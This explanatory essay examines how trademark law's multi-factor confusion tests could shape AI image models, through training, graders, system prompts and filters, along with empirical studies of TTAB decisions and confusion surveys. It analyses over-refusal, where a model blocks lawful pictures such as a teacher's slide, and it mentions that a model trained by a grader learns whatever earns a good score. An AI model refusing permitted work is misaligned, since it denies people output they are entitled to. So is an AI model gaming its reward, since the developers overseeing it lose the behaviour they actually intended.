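# Training AI models to respect trademark law's multi-factor tests

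## What is a legal multi-factor test, and what would it mean to train a model on one?

In a multi-factor legal test, a judge reaches one conclusion by considering a list of factors that have no fixed weights. American judges use such tests in many areas of law, for instance to decide whether copying a book counts as fair use, or whether a criminal defendant has waited too long for a trial. In trademark cases, the judge usually has to decide whether buyers are likely to be mistaken about who makes or sponsors a product. The factors include how similar the two names are, how closely related the goods are, and how carefully people buy them.

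Trademark law is now a concern for AI models that generate images and text. An image model can draw a famous logo in seconds, sometimes when nobody asked for one. A developer who wants to prevent unlawful uses has to build some version of the prohibition into the model or the software around it. Trademark law provides a question and some considerations for answering it, rather than a list of forbidden pictures, which would be fairly easy to implement. It is not obvious what a model trained on those considerations would learn, or what a program applying them would check.

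### What trademark law forbids

A trademark is a word, logo or other sign that tells buyers who makes or stands behind a product. In its 2023 decision *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products*, the Supreme Court explained that a mark has to identify a product's source ("this is a Nike") and distinguish that source from other brands. A mark may also catch the eye or carry a message, but a sign that identifies no source is not a trademark. The look of a product or its packaging can also identify its source, as the silver wrapper of a Hershey's Kiss does, and lawyers then call it trade dress. Trademark law protects the link between a sign and a source rather than the sign itself, so an airline and a faucet maker can both trade as Delta.

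Two provisions of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, define infringement by confusion. Under 15 U.S.C. §1114, a person is liable for using a copy or imitation of a registered mark in commerce without the owner's consent, in connection with selling, distributing or advertising goods or services, if the use is likely to cause confusion or mistake or to deceive. The section also covers copying the mark onto labels, packages or advertisements intended for use in commerce, again if confusion is likely. Section 1125(a) covers any word, name, symbol or device, registered or not. The confusion may be about one person's affiliation, connection or association with another, or about the origin, sponsorship or approval of the goods. A buyer who wrongly thinks a famous company licensed a shoe is therefore confused under this provision, even if the buyer knows the company did not make it.

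Courts treat the two provisions as essentially interchangeable, according to the trademark scholar Barton Beebe, in *Trademark Law*, his casebook. Owners of registered marks usually plead both, in case a defect turns up in the registration. (A separate provision, on dilution, protects famous marks even where nobody is confused.)

Judges have divided the infringement claim into anywhere from two to five elements. The longer lists are more useful for thinking about AI because they separate issues that are easy to mix up. In a 2012 case between Rosetta Stone and Google, a federal appeals court required the owner to prove that it had a valid mark, that the defendant used the mark in commerce without authorization, that the use was in connection with the sale or advertising of goods or services, and that the use was likely to confuse consumers. The multi-factor test is used to decide only the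 last of these, likelihood of confusion. The requirements about commerce and about goods or services concern what someone did with the mark. A picture that never leaves a hard drive doesn't infringe a trademark, even if it reproduces a logo exactly, so the phrase "infringing output" is always shorthand for an output whose likely use would infringe.

### The eight Polaroid factors

The statute gives no method for finding likely confusion, and judges have had to supply one. The best-known list comes from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Polaroid, whose business was mostly in optics and photography, had sued a company called Polarad, which sold microwave devices and television studio equipment. Where the products differ, wrote Judge Henry Friendly (1961), in *Polaroid Corporation v. Polarad Electronics Corporation*, the owner's chance of success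 "is a function of many variables". He named eight, and the facts of the case show most of them at work:

1. Strength of the mark. How firmly do buyers connect the sign with one source? "Polaroid" was a coined word and well known before Polarad existed, and Friendly counted it as strong.
2. Similarity of the marks. How alike are the two signs? Friendly found the similarity between the names great.
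3. Proximity of the products. How close are the two sets of goods? The nearest overlap was a television filter that Polarad sold but did not make, and Polaroid's own sales of such filters swung from $2,300 in 1953 to $303,000 in 1955.
4. Bridging the gap. If the goods differ, is the owner likely to move into the other company's market? Polaroid pointed to its lenses for television systems and its government research contracts involving electronics.
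5. Actual confusion. Has anyone already made the mistake? Somebody had written to Polarad's address in Brooklyn to ask about "Polaroid material designed for night driving". Friendly found the evidence of this kind unimpressive.
6. The defendant's good faith. Why did the newcomer choose its sign? Polarad's founder, Paul Odessey, said that he had combined his initials with the first letters of his friend Larry's name and added "rad" for radio. He also admitted to "some knowledge" of Polaroid.
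7. Quality of the defendant's product. Would a buyer who made the mistake come away thinking worse of the owner? Polarad said that its standards were high and that Polaroid's reputation had not suffered.
8. Sophistication of the buyers. How much do the customers know, and how carefully do they choose? Polarad sold to experienced industrial users and to the government.

Friendly wrote only about cases where the products differ, but courts in the Second Circuit now use his list in infringement cases generally. *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (Beebe, 2006) reports that other circuits have their own lists, typically of six to thirteen factors.

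Friendly's "function of many variables" lacks details that a computer would need to evaluate it. He gave no weights and no threshold, and he did not explain how to measure the variables. He also warned that the eight variables do not "exhaust the possibilities", so the list of inputs is open-ended.

Friendly decided the case on Polaroid's delay rather than on the function. Polaroid learned of Polarad in November 1945 but didn't sue until late 1956, by which time Polarad had grown from eight employees to 530. Friendly remained undecided about whether confusion was likely. He would have had little difficulty agreeing that it was unlikely if Polarad had sold only microwave equipment. But Polarad also worked in television, which "begins and ends with light waves" and so brought it closer to Polaroid's field. He was "by no means sure" that Polaroid would have won nothing if it had sued sooner.

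Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what is forbidden. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves much of that to the person who applies it to a case. Likelihood of confusion is a standard, and the eight factors guide the judge without turning it into a rule.

Some judges dislike open-ended multi-factor tests. Beebe quotes Frank Easterbrook, who complained in a 1990 conflict-of-laws case about tests that leave a trial judge to "slice and dice to taste", and who thought courts should decide by rules of law instead of using "a different recipe for each meal". But the Polaroid case shows an advantage of an open list of factors. Someone drafting a rule about optics and electronics would probably not have thought to provide for an electronics product that still begins and ends with light. Because the list was open,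 Friendly could take this into account when it came up.

### Where a prohibition can enter a model

Suppose that a company called Norvane makes famous running shoes with a forked arrow on the side. A user asks an image model for an advertisement for a new running shoe and names no brand. The model returns a handsome picture of a shoe with something very like a forked arrow on it, because so many of the shoes in its training pictures carried one. (Norvane is invented. Its likeness to the Norvan, a real trail-running shoe on REI's *Arc'teryx Norvan LD 4 Trail-Running Shoes* page, and to Norvine, a clothing seller's own brand on the wholesale site Faire, is accidental.)

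The developer could have intervened at several points. Before training, it could have removed the pictures that show the arrow, or painted the arrow out. After training, it could have used unlearning, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) so that the model stops producing the arrow but keeps as much of its other skill as possible. Refusal training also changes the weights, by showing the model many sample requests, each paired with the response the developer wants, such as a polite refusal or a shoe with plain sides. The developer can also have a second model, called a grader, score the image model's own pictures, and then train the image model to make high-scoring kinds of picture more often. The prohibition is then in the grader's instructions, and the image model learns whatever earns a good score, which may not quite match what the developer meant by them.

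A system prompt is text that a developer places before every user's request, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The developer could use it, for example, to tell the model not to draw the logos of real companies. Finally, the developer can install a filter, a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, or pictures before they reach the user, and blocks or alters the ones it catches.

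Data removal, unlearning, refusal training and a grader's reward all make the model less likely to draw the arrow on requests that resemble those it trained on. This is a trained tendency, so nobody can read the prohibition in the weights, and an oddly worded request may still produce the arrow. A filter is an external check that runs on every picture. The developer can test it separately from the model, and a correction takes effect once installed. However, many filters are themselves trained models with tendencies of their own. A system prompt combines features of both approaches, because its text is readable and easy to change, but its effect depends on how reliably training has made the model follow instructions.

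The content of the prohibition is a separate choice from its location. "Never draw a forked arrow on a shoe" is a rule that somebody at the company wrote after thinking about the law, and a model can obey it without any notion of confusion. "Do not produce pictures whose use would be likely to confuse buyers" requires the model to weigh the factors itself. Developers can put either instruction in a grader, a system prompt or a filter, but data removal and unlearning suit only a prohibition that names something to delete. Only the instruction about confusion trains a model on the multi-factor test in the full sense, since the rule about arrows trains it on a lawyer's guess at how the test would usually come out.

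Whatever the developer chooses, it can make two kinds of error. It can let an infringing output through, or it can block or weaken a lawful one, which AI developers call over-refusal. When to block depends on how the developer weighs these errors. Let *p* be the probability that the use of a picture would infringe, *M* the harm of letting an infringing picture through, and *B* the harm of blocking a lawful one. Blocking has the lower expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *M*). A developer who considers a missed infringement nine times as harmful as a wrongful block should therefore block every picture with a *p* above 0.1, even though nearly nine in ten pictures just above that threshold are lawful.

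Those costs are the developer's own, and they probably favor blocking. A trademark owner who finds an infringing advertisement may sue, while a user who can't get a lawful picture will usually just try another tool. The formula also assumes *p* is known, but for a trademark *p* depends on facts that may not appear in the request or the picture.

### The Norvane advertisement, factor by factor

Friendly's eight factors ask for the following when the picture is the shoe with the forked arrow.

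| Factor | What a court would want to know | Can the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | How well buyers know Norvane's arrow | Largely; a famous logo turns up often in training data |
| Similarity of the marks | How close the drawn arrow is to Norvane's | Yes, though not what the user adds or crops afterwards |
| Proximity of the products | What the user sells | No; the picture shows a shoe, but the user may sell insoles, race entries or nothing |
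| Bridging the gap | Whether Norvane is likely to enter the user's market | No; that depends on Norvane's plans |
| Actual confusion | Whether the advertisement has misled anyone | No; no buyer has seen it yet |
| Good faith | Why the user wants this picture | Seldom; now and then a prompt gives it away |
| Quality of the product | How good the user's goods are | No |
| Sophistication of the buyers | Who will buy, and with how much care | Only if the request describes the audience |

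The model has a good view of two factors out of eight. How much that matters becomes clear if three people send the same request and get the same picture. One works for Norvane's advertising agency and has the company's permission. Another sells cheap running shoes on an online marketplace and will put the picture at the top of the listing. The third teaches a class on advertising and wants a slide. Only the marketplace seller is likely to infringe. A check that takes nothing but the request and the picture as its inputs has to give all three the same answer, so it either lets the seller through or blocks two people who have done nothing wrong. Better image recognition would not help, because the pictures are identical. (Reviews, comparisons and parodies add further lawful uses, with doctrines of their own.)

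Some of the facts are missing only because nobody supplied them. A model could ask what the user sells and to whom. A developer who builds the model into a marketplace's listing tool already knows that the pictures will advertise goods, and can say so in the system prompt. Users' answers are less reliable about intent, since a seller who means to mislead buyers can also mislead a model. Odessey's story about his initials may well have been true, but anyone can tell a similar story, and Friendly could weigh it against Odessey's admission about Polaroid.

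Other facts do not yet exist when the model draws the picture. No buyer has been confused, and the shoe may not be in production. Friendly could look back on some sixteen years of Polarad's business, with sales figures, misdirected letters and executives' testimony in the record. A model that must decide before the advertisement runs can at best forecast what such a record would contain.

A trademark claim can also rest on something other than what an image or advertisement displays. In *Rescuecom v. Google* (2009), which Beebe reprints, a computer-repair franchise complained that Google sold its name as a search keyword to its competitors, so that people who searched for Rescuecom saw the competitors' advertisements. Those advertisements did not display Rescuecom's mark, so a filter that scanned them for the word "Rescuecom" would have found nothing to block. The trial judge dismissed the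 case partly because the mark did not appear, but the Second Circuit revived it, holding that the complaint adequately described a use of the mark in commerce. The court did not decide whether Rescuecom could prove a violation.

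## What would a model learn from court decisions used as training labels?

Court decisions are easy to turn into training data because each one describes a dispute and ends with an answer. A developer could collect a few thousand, label each "infringes" or "does not infringe", and train a model to predict the label from the description. But the judge who decides the case also writes the description, usually after knowing how the case will come out. The decisions also leave out disputes that ended before a court ruled.

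### Reichert's thirteen factors

The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board (TTAB) decides US disputes over registering marks. A company can oppose someone else's application there or ask the Board to cancel a registration. The Board decides whether confusion is likely using thirteen factors that an appeals court listed in 1973 in *In re E.I. DuPont DeNemours & Co.* The first two are the similarity of the marks and the relatedness of the goods or services. The others include the fame of the older mark, the number of similar marks already in use, and any actual confusion.

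Thomas Reichert (2025), in *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont*, tried to find out which of the thirteen DuPont factors matter. He collected 3,999 TTAB decisions from 2000 to 2025, about twelve times as many as Beebe coded by hand in his 2006 study of federal trial courts. He left out appeals against an examiner's refusal, cases that turned on something other than confusion, and interim orders. He sent each opinion to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, with a prompt that defined every factor. For each pair of marks the Board compared, Claude scored each factor from −5 (strongly against confusion) to +5 (strongly for it) and quoted the passage supporting the score.

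Reichert fitted logistic regressions to these scores. If *P* is the probability that the Board finds confusion, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores for the marks and the goods, the two-factor version is

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*s*₁ + *b*₂*s*₂.

Reichert's smaller model classified 99.37% of outcomes correctly, and a version with all thirteen factors reached 99.79%. In the full version, each extra point for similarity of the marks multiplied the odds of a confusion finding by about six (*e*^1.82), and each extra point for the goods by about five (*e*^1.62). Ten of the other eleven factors had no statistically significant effect. The exception was "the extent of potential confusion", which, as Reichert points out, nearly restates the conclusion.

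An even simpler rule did about as well. It predicts confusion if and only if both of the first two factors favor it, and it was right on 99.52% of 4,757 comparisons.

| The Board's findings | Comparisons | Confusion found | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and goods both favor confusion | 3,405 | 3,386 | 99.44% |
| Only the marks favor it | 537 | 3 | 99.44% |
| Only the goods favor it | 538 | 1 | 99.81% |
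| Neither favors it | 277 | 0 | 100% |

A program that always predicted confusion would have been right on 71% of these comparisons, so the rule improves accuracy a lot. (Elsewhere Reichert describes the outcomes as nearly even, about 2,400 to 2,100, which doesn't fit his table.) He concludes that the other eleven factors are "decorative". The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Board, accepts that one factor can be enough to defeat a claim of confusion. It reaffirmed this in April 2026 in *Fuente v. Vaporous*, according to IP Update's *Likelihood of confusion*.

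Most of the cases where the Board found confusion although the rule predicted none involved a famous mark. For instance, the Board found that buyers who saw Trek snack bars in a bicycle shop would assume that the bicycle company sponsored the bars. These exceptions matter for image models, which are most likely to reproduce famous marks, but this dataset contains only a handful of decisions in which fame changed the result.

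Reichert describes several checks on Claude's scoring. He ran the model at a low temperature, a setting that reduces randomness, and had it flag unusual opinions for a person to inspect. His software displayed each opinion with the scores in the margin and the supporting quotations highlighted, so a reviewer could compare them quickly. He also mentions spot checks, and cites a study by Jonathan Choi in which GPT-4 matched trained research assistants at classifying Supreme Court opinions. But he gives no rate of agreement between Claude and human readers on his own TTAB opinions, and he doesn't report testing the regressions on decisions that weren't used to fit them.

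### What the 99% measures

The scores come from opinions, which the Board writes to justify a result. In a recent case, August Storck, which sells Merci chocolate, tried to stop another company from registering Danke for chocolate bars. Both words mean "thanks". Bloomberg Law's *'Danke,' 'Merci' Chocolate Trademarks Can Coexist, Board Says* (2026) reports that the Board found several factors favored confusion but that the substantial differences between the marks outweighed them. Anyone who has read that the marks differ substantially can guess the outcome. The hard part of the case is deciding, from just the words and the chocolate bars, whether a shared meaning makes up for a different look and sound. Reichert's regression uses scores that already reflect the Board's decision on that question.

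Reichert attributes the redundancy of the eleven factors partly to what the legal scholar Dan Simon calls coherence-based reasoning, in which people unconsciously adjust their reading of ambiguous evidence to fit the conclusion they are forming. Beebe used the word "stampeding" for judges bringing the remaining factors into line with a result that a few factors have already decided. But there is no obvious reason why the adjustment would stop at those eleven. A panel leaning toward allowing a registration may also come to see the marks as less alike. The first two factors would then predict the outcome partly because the panel's leaning had influenced how it judged them.

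Claude may have added to the effect, since it read each opinion whole, including the result. If it had randomly misread the direction of the first factor in 2% of comparisons, the rule could hardly have reached 99.5% accuracy. So either Claude read the directions almost perfectly, or its mistakes tended to agree with the result. A check of a few hundred scores by people who had not seen the results would help show which happened.

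Reichert told Robertson (2026), in *Only 2 of 13 DuPont factors decide nearly all US TTAB cases*, that his reaction to the first results was "Okay, what's wrong?" He decided that data could look this clean if people were applying a simple heuristic. That may be part of the explanation, but it fits poorly with a 1984 argument his paper relies on, in which George Priest and Benjamin Klein say that parties settle the clear cases and leave the close ones for a tribunal. If the parties could have predicted the result 99.5% of the time by answering two questions, few of the losers would have paid for a full proceeding. More plausibly, the two sides disagreed about whether the marks were similar or the goods related, and the opinion records who won that argument.

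The 99% figures therefore measure how internally consistent the Board's opinions are. They are good evidence that the Board rarely finds similar marks and related goods and then rules out confusion on some other ground. They don't show how often anyone could predict a ruling from the marks, the goods and the parties' evidence. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the Board's findings and result from each file, and use decisions issued after the model's training ended, because a language model may have read the older ones.

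Another gap separates this dataset from an AI model's outputs. In *Reading list and comments*, the trademark scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2025) replied to Reichert that the Board judges registration in the abstract, while a court judging infringement considers all the relevant context. Registration disputes seldom include evidence of actual confusion or intent. In Reichert's data, evidence of actual confusion favored either side in only 16.3% of comparisons. The defendant's good faith is one of Friendly's eight factors but is not a separate factor among the thirteen in DuPont, though Beebe found that intent mattered in court. Reichert accepts the distinction between the Board and the courts, and told Robertson that he plans to study court decisions next.

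The difference is large for the Norvane advertisement. The marketplace seller and the teacher with a slide are not applying to register anything, so no TTAB decision would teach a model to treat them differently. Even applying the two-factor rule requires knowing what goods the user sells, which the model can't tell from the picture.

### Predicting from less than the opinion

Even a tribunal's own findings on each factor do not always predict its decision. Bhambhoria, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Low-Resource Legal Decision Making*, studied the EU General Court's rulings on trademark confusion. Lawyers labeled five factors in each judgment: the similarity of the goods, the visual, phonetic and conceptual similarity of the marks, and the attention that buyers pay. When lawyers were asked to predict the outcomes from those labels alone, they reached a macro F1 score of about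 86%. (For each outcome, F1 combines the share of predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of cases with that outcome that were correctly identified. Macro F1 averages the scores for the two outcomes.) The researchers attribute the errors partly to short closing remarks that shifted a judgment, courts that gave one feature extra attention, and mistakes in the labels.

The researchers' best model, which read excerpts from the judgments, scored 83%. Its training also shows a danger in collecting labels from wherever they are available. The researchers had only 213 annotated judgments for training, so they built 2,852 more examples from decisions of lower tribunals. When they shuffled these in with the judgments, their main model's score fell from 79% to 66%. It rose to 83% only when they introduced the examples in order of difficulty and finished training on the annotated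 judgments. They had made the extra examples partly by joining sentences at random, so differences between tribunals aren't the only cause of the drop.

Prediction is harder when a model gets no findings. In *Automating Abercrombie*, Adarsh, Ash and colleagues (2024) predicted how examiners at the US trademark office would rule on a different question, whether a mark is inherently distinctive. Buyers immediately take a distinctive mark, such as "Apple" for computers, as a sign of source, while a descriptive name like "Pizza Hut" mostly tells them what the product is. Distinctiveness also bears on the strength of a mark, one of the confusion factors. The researchers used the mark itself, the description of the goods and a few other details of the application as inputs. They trained on about a million applications filed between 2012 and 2017 and tested on about 264,000 from 2019.

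Their best model agreed with the office 86% of the time, but 84% of the test marks were distinctive, so a program that always answered "distinctive" would score 84%. Given one mark of each kind, the model ranked the distinctive one higher 77% of the time, but at the ordinary threshold it identified only 27% of the marks that were not distinctive. A smaller version did learn something about context. It gave "Watermelon" a 0.67 chance of being distinctive for computer hardware and 0.49 for distributing fruit. It was also fairly reliable when it was confident. It gave 46% of the marks a chance above 0.9, and 93% of those were distinctive.

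Adarsh and colleagues considered training on court cases but decided against it. Courts often omit a mark's registration number, the class of its goods or its exact degree of distinctiveness, and there are too few decisions to train a model of this kind. Their models were small by today's standards, and a current one would probably score higher. But it would still face a problem they emphasize. People often disagree about distinctiveness, and one court called the classification "a tricky business at best".

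Narrower questions seem easier. *Automatic similarity detection for trademark* (2026) uses 107,570 records of practice and decisions from the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) to predict whether the office will treat two kinds of goods as similar. Its best model reached an F1 score above 90% using descriptions of the goods and some facts about the context of the decision. Similarity of goods is one of Reichert's two decisive factors, and the model predicts it without reading an opinion. Much of what it learns, though, is presumably how the office habitually compares goods. Private search engines that use machine learning offer applicants a broader service. They generally aim to list possible conflicts with a proposed mark and recommend whether to go ahead with the application, according to Katyal and Kesari's *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the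 Private Sector* (2020).

A model can predict one factor well and still get the outcome wrong. In a 2023 thesis at TU Wien, Haller built a program called TrademarkML to predict the results of oppositions. None of its optimized models used the similarity of the goods, so it could not correctly predict cases in which an opposition partly failed.

Trademark offices have been cautious about using AI. The EUIPO launched a tool in November 2025 that warns applicants about possible conflicts with earlier marks before they file, according to CITMA's *EUIPO launches new AI-powered screening tool* (2025). But the International Trademark Association knew of no office with a fully integrated AI system for analyzing confusion when it published *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (2026). The association wants AI to assist examiners, who would still do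 the legal reasoning. Its report describes the DuPont factors as a sliding scale on which no factor outweighs any other. A model trained on Reichert's scores would learn something very different from this official account of the test.

### Disagreement as a limit on accuracy

If the judges who supply the labels disagree, no model can agree with all of them. In the opinions that Beebe coded, trademark owners won on confusion 37% of the time in the Second Circuit and 64% of the time in the Ninth, which covers California and other western states. If both circuits had seen the same mix of cases, this 27-point gap would mean that they would decide at least 27% of those cases differently.

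Now take a classifier that gives one answer per case, without knowing which circuit will hear it. Where the circuits agree, it can match both. Where they disagree, it matches exactly one. Its average agreement with the two is therefore at most

(1 − *d*) + *d*/2 = 1 − *d*/2 ≤ 1 − 0.135 = 86.5%.

A larger model or more data would not raise this limit. Including the circuit that will decide the case as an input to the classifier would remove it, but the developer of an image model rarely knows where a trademark owner would sue, if at all.

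The circuits probably don't see the same mix of cases. Different industries cluster in New York and California, and trademark owners have some choice about where to file. If lawyers know that judges in one circuit tend to favor owners, defendants there will settle cases they would have fought elsewhere. This can make the two circuits' win rates more similar even though their judges apply different standards. Win rates can also differ between circuits that would decide every case alike, because different disputes reach a decision in each. Beebe had 331 opinions for the whole country, so each circuit's rate is based on a modest number.

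The true limit could be higher or lower than 86.5%. Two courts that each find for the owner half the time might still decide the same case differently. Measuring the disagreement properly would require giving judges from both circuits the same case files.

### The disputes that leave no label

Few disputes end in a decision, judging by Reichert's figures. Companies file about 6,500 oppositions and 2,200 cancellation petitions with the Board each year. His dataset averages about 160 decisions a year, under 2% of the filings. Many of the others settle or end in default.

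Priest and Klein's argument suggests that the cases missing from court decisions are mostly the easy ones. That suits a scholar studying how judges handle hard cases, but a developer needs the easy ones, because most requests that reach an image model are probably easy, and the model has to get those right before its handling of the hard ones matters much.

A model trained on court decisions will also overestimate the probability of infringement if infringement is more common in those cases than in the pictures users request. Suppose that half of the training cases involve infringement, but only one in a hundred requested pictures would infringe. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 before correction. To correct for the rarer infringement, the developer multiplies these odds by the odds in use, 1 to 99, and divides by the odds in training, 1 to 1. The result is 9 to 99, a probability of about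 0.083. In the earlier example, a missed infringement was nine times as harmful as a wrongful block, so the developer blocked every picture above 0.1. With that threshold, the developer should allow this picture, but would block it if they used the raw score.

This correction assumes, probably wrongly, that the lawful uses in the training data resemble the lawful uses in practice. Hardly anyone sues a teacher for showing a logo on a slide, or a runner for naming a shoe in a review, so uses like these produce almost no decisions to label "does not infringe". The lawful uses in court records are the ones that some owner thought worth suing over. A model trained only on decisions would see famous marks mainly in disputes, and it could easily learn to treat any appearance of a mark as suspicious, which would lead to over-refusal. A developer can add examples of plainly lawful uses, labeled by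 its own lawyers. These labels would be opinions rather than rulings, but they are probably good enough for easy cases.

Some weak claims also end before anyone rules on them. Reichert cites a 2011 report to Congress by the US trademark office, in which small businesses described abandoning applications after a larger company sent them a threatening letter, because they couldn't afford to fight regardless of the claim's merits. If a developer enlarged its dataset by counting every withdrawal or settlement as a win for the owner, the model would partly learn which side had more money.

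Labels can also go out of date. Bhambhoria and colleagues used only judgments from 2008 onward because EU trademark law had changed so much. In the United States, a higher court can overturn the decision a label is based on. The Board once found no likely confusion between Frito-Lay and Fido Lay, a name for pet treats. In 2000 the Federal Circuit vacated that finding because the Board had given too little weight to Frito-Lay's fame. A model trained on the Board's original answer would learn an error that the appeals court had corrected.

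An appeals court can also change how opinions are written without changing many results. In 2019, in *In re Guild Mortgage*, the Federal Circuit vacated a decision because the Board had not discussed evidence that two companies had coexisted for over forty years with no known confusion. The ruling gives the Board a reason to discuss more factors in later opinions, even when they don't affect the outcome. A model trained on the wording of older opinions might then misread the newer ones. In either case, the developer would have to correct the dataset and retrain any model that had learned from the old labels.

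## Can surveys and experiments show where confusion or dilution begins?

Likely confusion is partly a fact about buyers, so lawyers can try to measure it. A party to a trademark case may hire an expert to show products to a few hundred people and ask who makes them. The resulting percentage carries more information than a win or a loss. Experts can also survey pictures that nobody has sued over, including the easy ones missing from court records. Tushnet (2026) remarks in *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception*, her notes from a panel of legal scholars, that trademark law is unusual in using surveys. Judges also decide how people understand threats, or an employer's statements to its workers, without surveying anyone.

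### Two ways to ask about confusion

The Eveready format takes its name from *Union Carbide v. Ever-Ready* (1976), in which the maker of Eveready batteries sued a company with nearly the same name. An interviewer shows each respondent only the defendant's product and asks who makes it, why they think so, and what else the company makes. The last question helps identify people who recognize a brand but don't know its owner. Someone who answers "batteries" has probably thought of Eveready, even if they have never heard of Union Carbide.

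The Squirt format comes from a 1980 dispute over two drinks, Squirt and Quirst. The interviewer presents two marks and asks whether they come from the same company or different ones. *An Empirical Examination of Consumer Survey Use in Trademark Litigation* (Brown, Brison and Batista, 2019) reports that critics consider the questions in both formats potentially leading. The Squirt question invites a comparison that shoppers may never make. But it can also understate confusion, because respondents who see two very similar names may reason that no company would use both and answer "different".

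An Eveready survey works only if respondents can recall the older brand unprompted, so it suits famous marks such as Norvane's arrow. The owner of a little-known mark has more reason to choose the Squirt format. For example, Expert Witness Profiler's *Marketing Expert's Consumer Confusion Survey Admitted* describes how a court accepted a Squirt-style survey that presented products in sequence in a dispute between the clothing brands KÜHL and IBKÜL.

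Some people will name a famous company whatever they see. To correct for this, the expert shows a second group a control, which is a product that resembles the defendant's but lacks the disputed feature. For the Norvane advertisement, the test group could see the shoe with the forked arrow, and the control group the same shoe with plain sides. Suppose that 30% of the test group say Norvane makes the shoe. In the control group 12% say so too, perhaps because Norvane is the first running-shoe company they think of. The net rate of confusion is the difference:

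30% − 12% = 18%.

With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this net rate runs from about 10% to 26%.

The net rate also depends on the control. If the control shoe had a single-pointed arrow, more people in the control group might name Norvane, and the net rate would fall. If it differed from the test shoe in shape and color as well, the net rate would probably rise, but some of the increase would come from resemblances Norvane has no right to prevent. The expert therefore has to decide which features Norvane can claim before measuring how many people those features confuse.

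### How much confusion is enough?

Courts have not set a fixed percentage. In 1976 the Seventh Circuit refused to dismiss 15% as small when the maker of Beefeater gin sued a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater. In 1983, in *Henri's Food Products v. Kraft*, the same court thought 7.6% counted against the trademark owner. The 18% in the example would probably help Norvane, although the bottom of its confidence interval falls between 7.6% and 15%.

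A survey can fail even when it shows a much higher figure. Brown and colleagues describe a case in which Black & Decker's survey showed 47% confusion and the jury awarded the company $54 million. The judge ordered a new trial because the survey had not established what caused the confusion and had not reproduced market conditions. Without a proper control, nobody knows how much of the 47% is guesswork, as with the 30% in the Norvane example.

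Andrew Michaels, a speaker in Tushnet's notes, distinguishes two parts of "likelihood of confusion": an empirical prediction of how many people the mark will confuse, and a normative judgment about whether that is enough to hold someone liable. Most circuits, including the Ninth, treat the whole issue as factual, while a minority, including the Second, treat it as a legal question that rests on facts. Another participant, Mark McKenna, said the standard is supposed to be confusion among a substantial number of reasonable consumers. A survey can estimate the number, but a court still has to decide whether it is substantial.

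Survey respondents should also be likely buyers of the defendant's product, because other people's mistakes are weak evidence of confusion in that market. In *Valador v. HTC* (2017), a court excluded a survey that had questioned the wrong population, used no control and asked leading questions, among other faults. The Tenth Circuit upheld the exclusion of another flawed confusion survey in a case involving a company called Elevations, according to IMS Legal Strategies, a firm whose own expert worked for the other side.

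A survey's wording can make an ordinary association look like confusion. A bar called the Brooklyn Dodger Sports Bar will remind people of the baseball team whoever owns it. When the Los Angeles Dodgers sued the bar, the court rejected their survey partly because several questions were leading and the answers showed only an association.

Tushnet is studying a related problem with Christopher Sprigman and Stephan Tontrup. The Lanham Act covers confusion about "affiliation" and "connection", but nobody tells survey respondents what these words mean in law. Someone who sees a can of Poppi Lemon-Lime and thinks of Sprite may truthfully say there is a connection, even if they don't believe Sprite's maker has anything to do with Poppi. The survey would count them as confused although they have made no mistake. The three researchers plan to teach respondents the legal meanings first, and to let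 them answer that a product is merely "about" the trademark owner. They have not yet reported results.

A simple tally of survey answers also counts a guess the same as a firm belief. *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* describes experiments with versions of both formats that also measure how sure people are, in one case on a seven-point scale. A developer could use such answers as finer labels. In the Jack Daniel's case, Justice Sotomayor warned courts against giving surveys "uncritical or undue weight", according to Analysis Group's *Confusing?*.

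### Do surveys change results?

Brown and colleagues examined 843 federal infringement and dilution cases from 2007 to 2017. Judges mentioned surveys in 182 of them, or 22%, up from 17% in an earlier study of 2000 to 2006. In just 69 cases, or 8%, the judge discussed survey evidence that a party had submitted. (The 12% printed in the article is wrong.) Surveys are probably used more often than this, because companies can use them to force a settlement, or keep quiet about a result they don't like.

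In the infringement cases that involved surveys, owners who submitted one won more often. Brown and colleagues report that, after accounting for the similarity of the marks, the strength of the older mark and the proximity of the goods, a finding of confusion was over twelve times as likely with an owner's survey. Defendants' surveys had no significant effect. An owner's survey was no longer a significant predictor in a model that included whether the judge had credited each survey, meaning that the judge saw at least some value in it. In their fullest model, which added the circuits, a credited owner's survey did predict a finding of confusion. But a judge who is leaning toward the owner may be more likely to credit the owner's survey.

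Their counts by similarity of the marks show where the owners with surveys did better.

| Similarity of the marks | Owner won, with a survey | Owner won, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 14 of 16 | 2 of 5 |
| Middling | 5 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| Weak | 6 of 17 | 3 of 8 |

Owners with a survey won over 30% of weak cases, which Brown and colleagues take as evidence that surveys remain persuasive even there, but owners without a survey won about as often. Owners with a survey did clearly better only when the marks were already very similar, and owners with strong cases may be more willing to pay for one. There are too few cases to settle the matter, and two of the column totals don't match the counts.

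Courts seldom hold the lack of a survey against a party. Fewer than 4% of the judges inferred from it that a case was weak. One exception was the Indianapolis Colts' suit against a Baltimore football club, in which the appeals court accepted the Colts' survey and faulted the club for not answering it with one of its own.

Reichert's newer work suggests when this kind of evidence might matter. According to Tushnet's notes, Reichert used a language model to code about 11,000 federal court opinions from 1970 to 2025. The similarity of the marks and the proximity of the goods predicted 93.5% of the results, compared with over 99% at the TTAB. This time he also checked 1,002 of the scores by hand, and agreed with the model on direction every time and on weight 97% of the time. When both main factors favored confusion but the court found no likelihood of confusion, a lack of actual confusion was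 a common reason. Some courts treat a survey as evidence of actual confusion, so a defendant's survey could in principle supply that reason. However, Brown and colleagues found no sign that it usually does.

### Dilution and the six blurring factors

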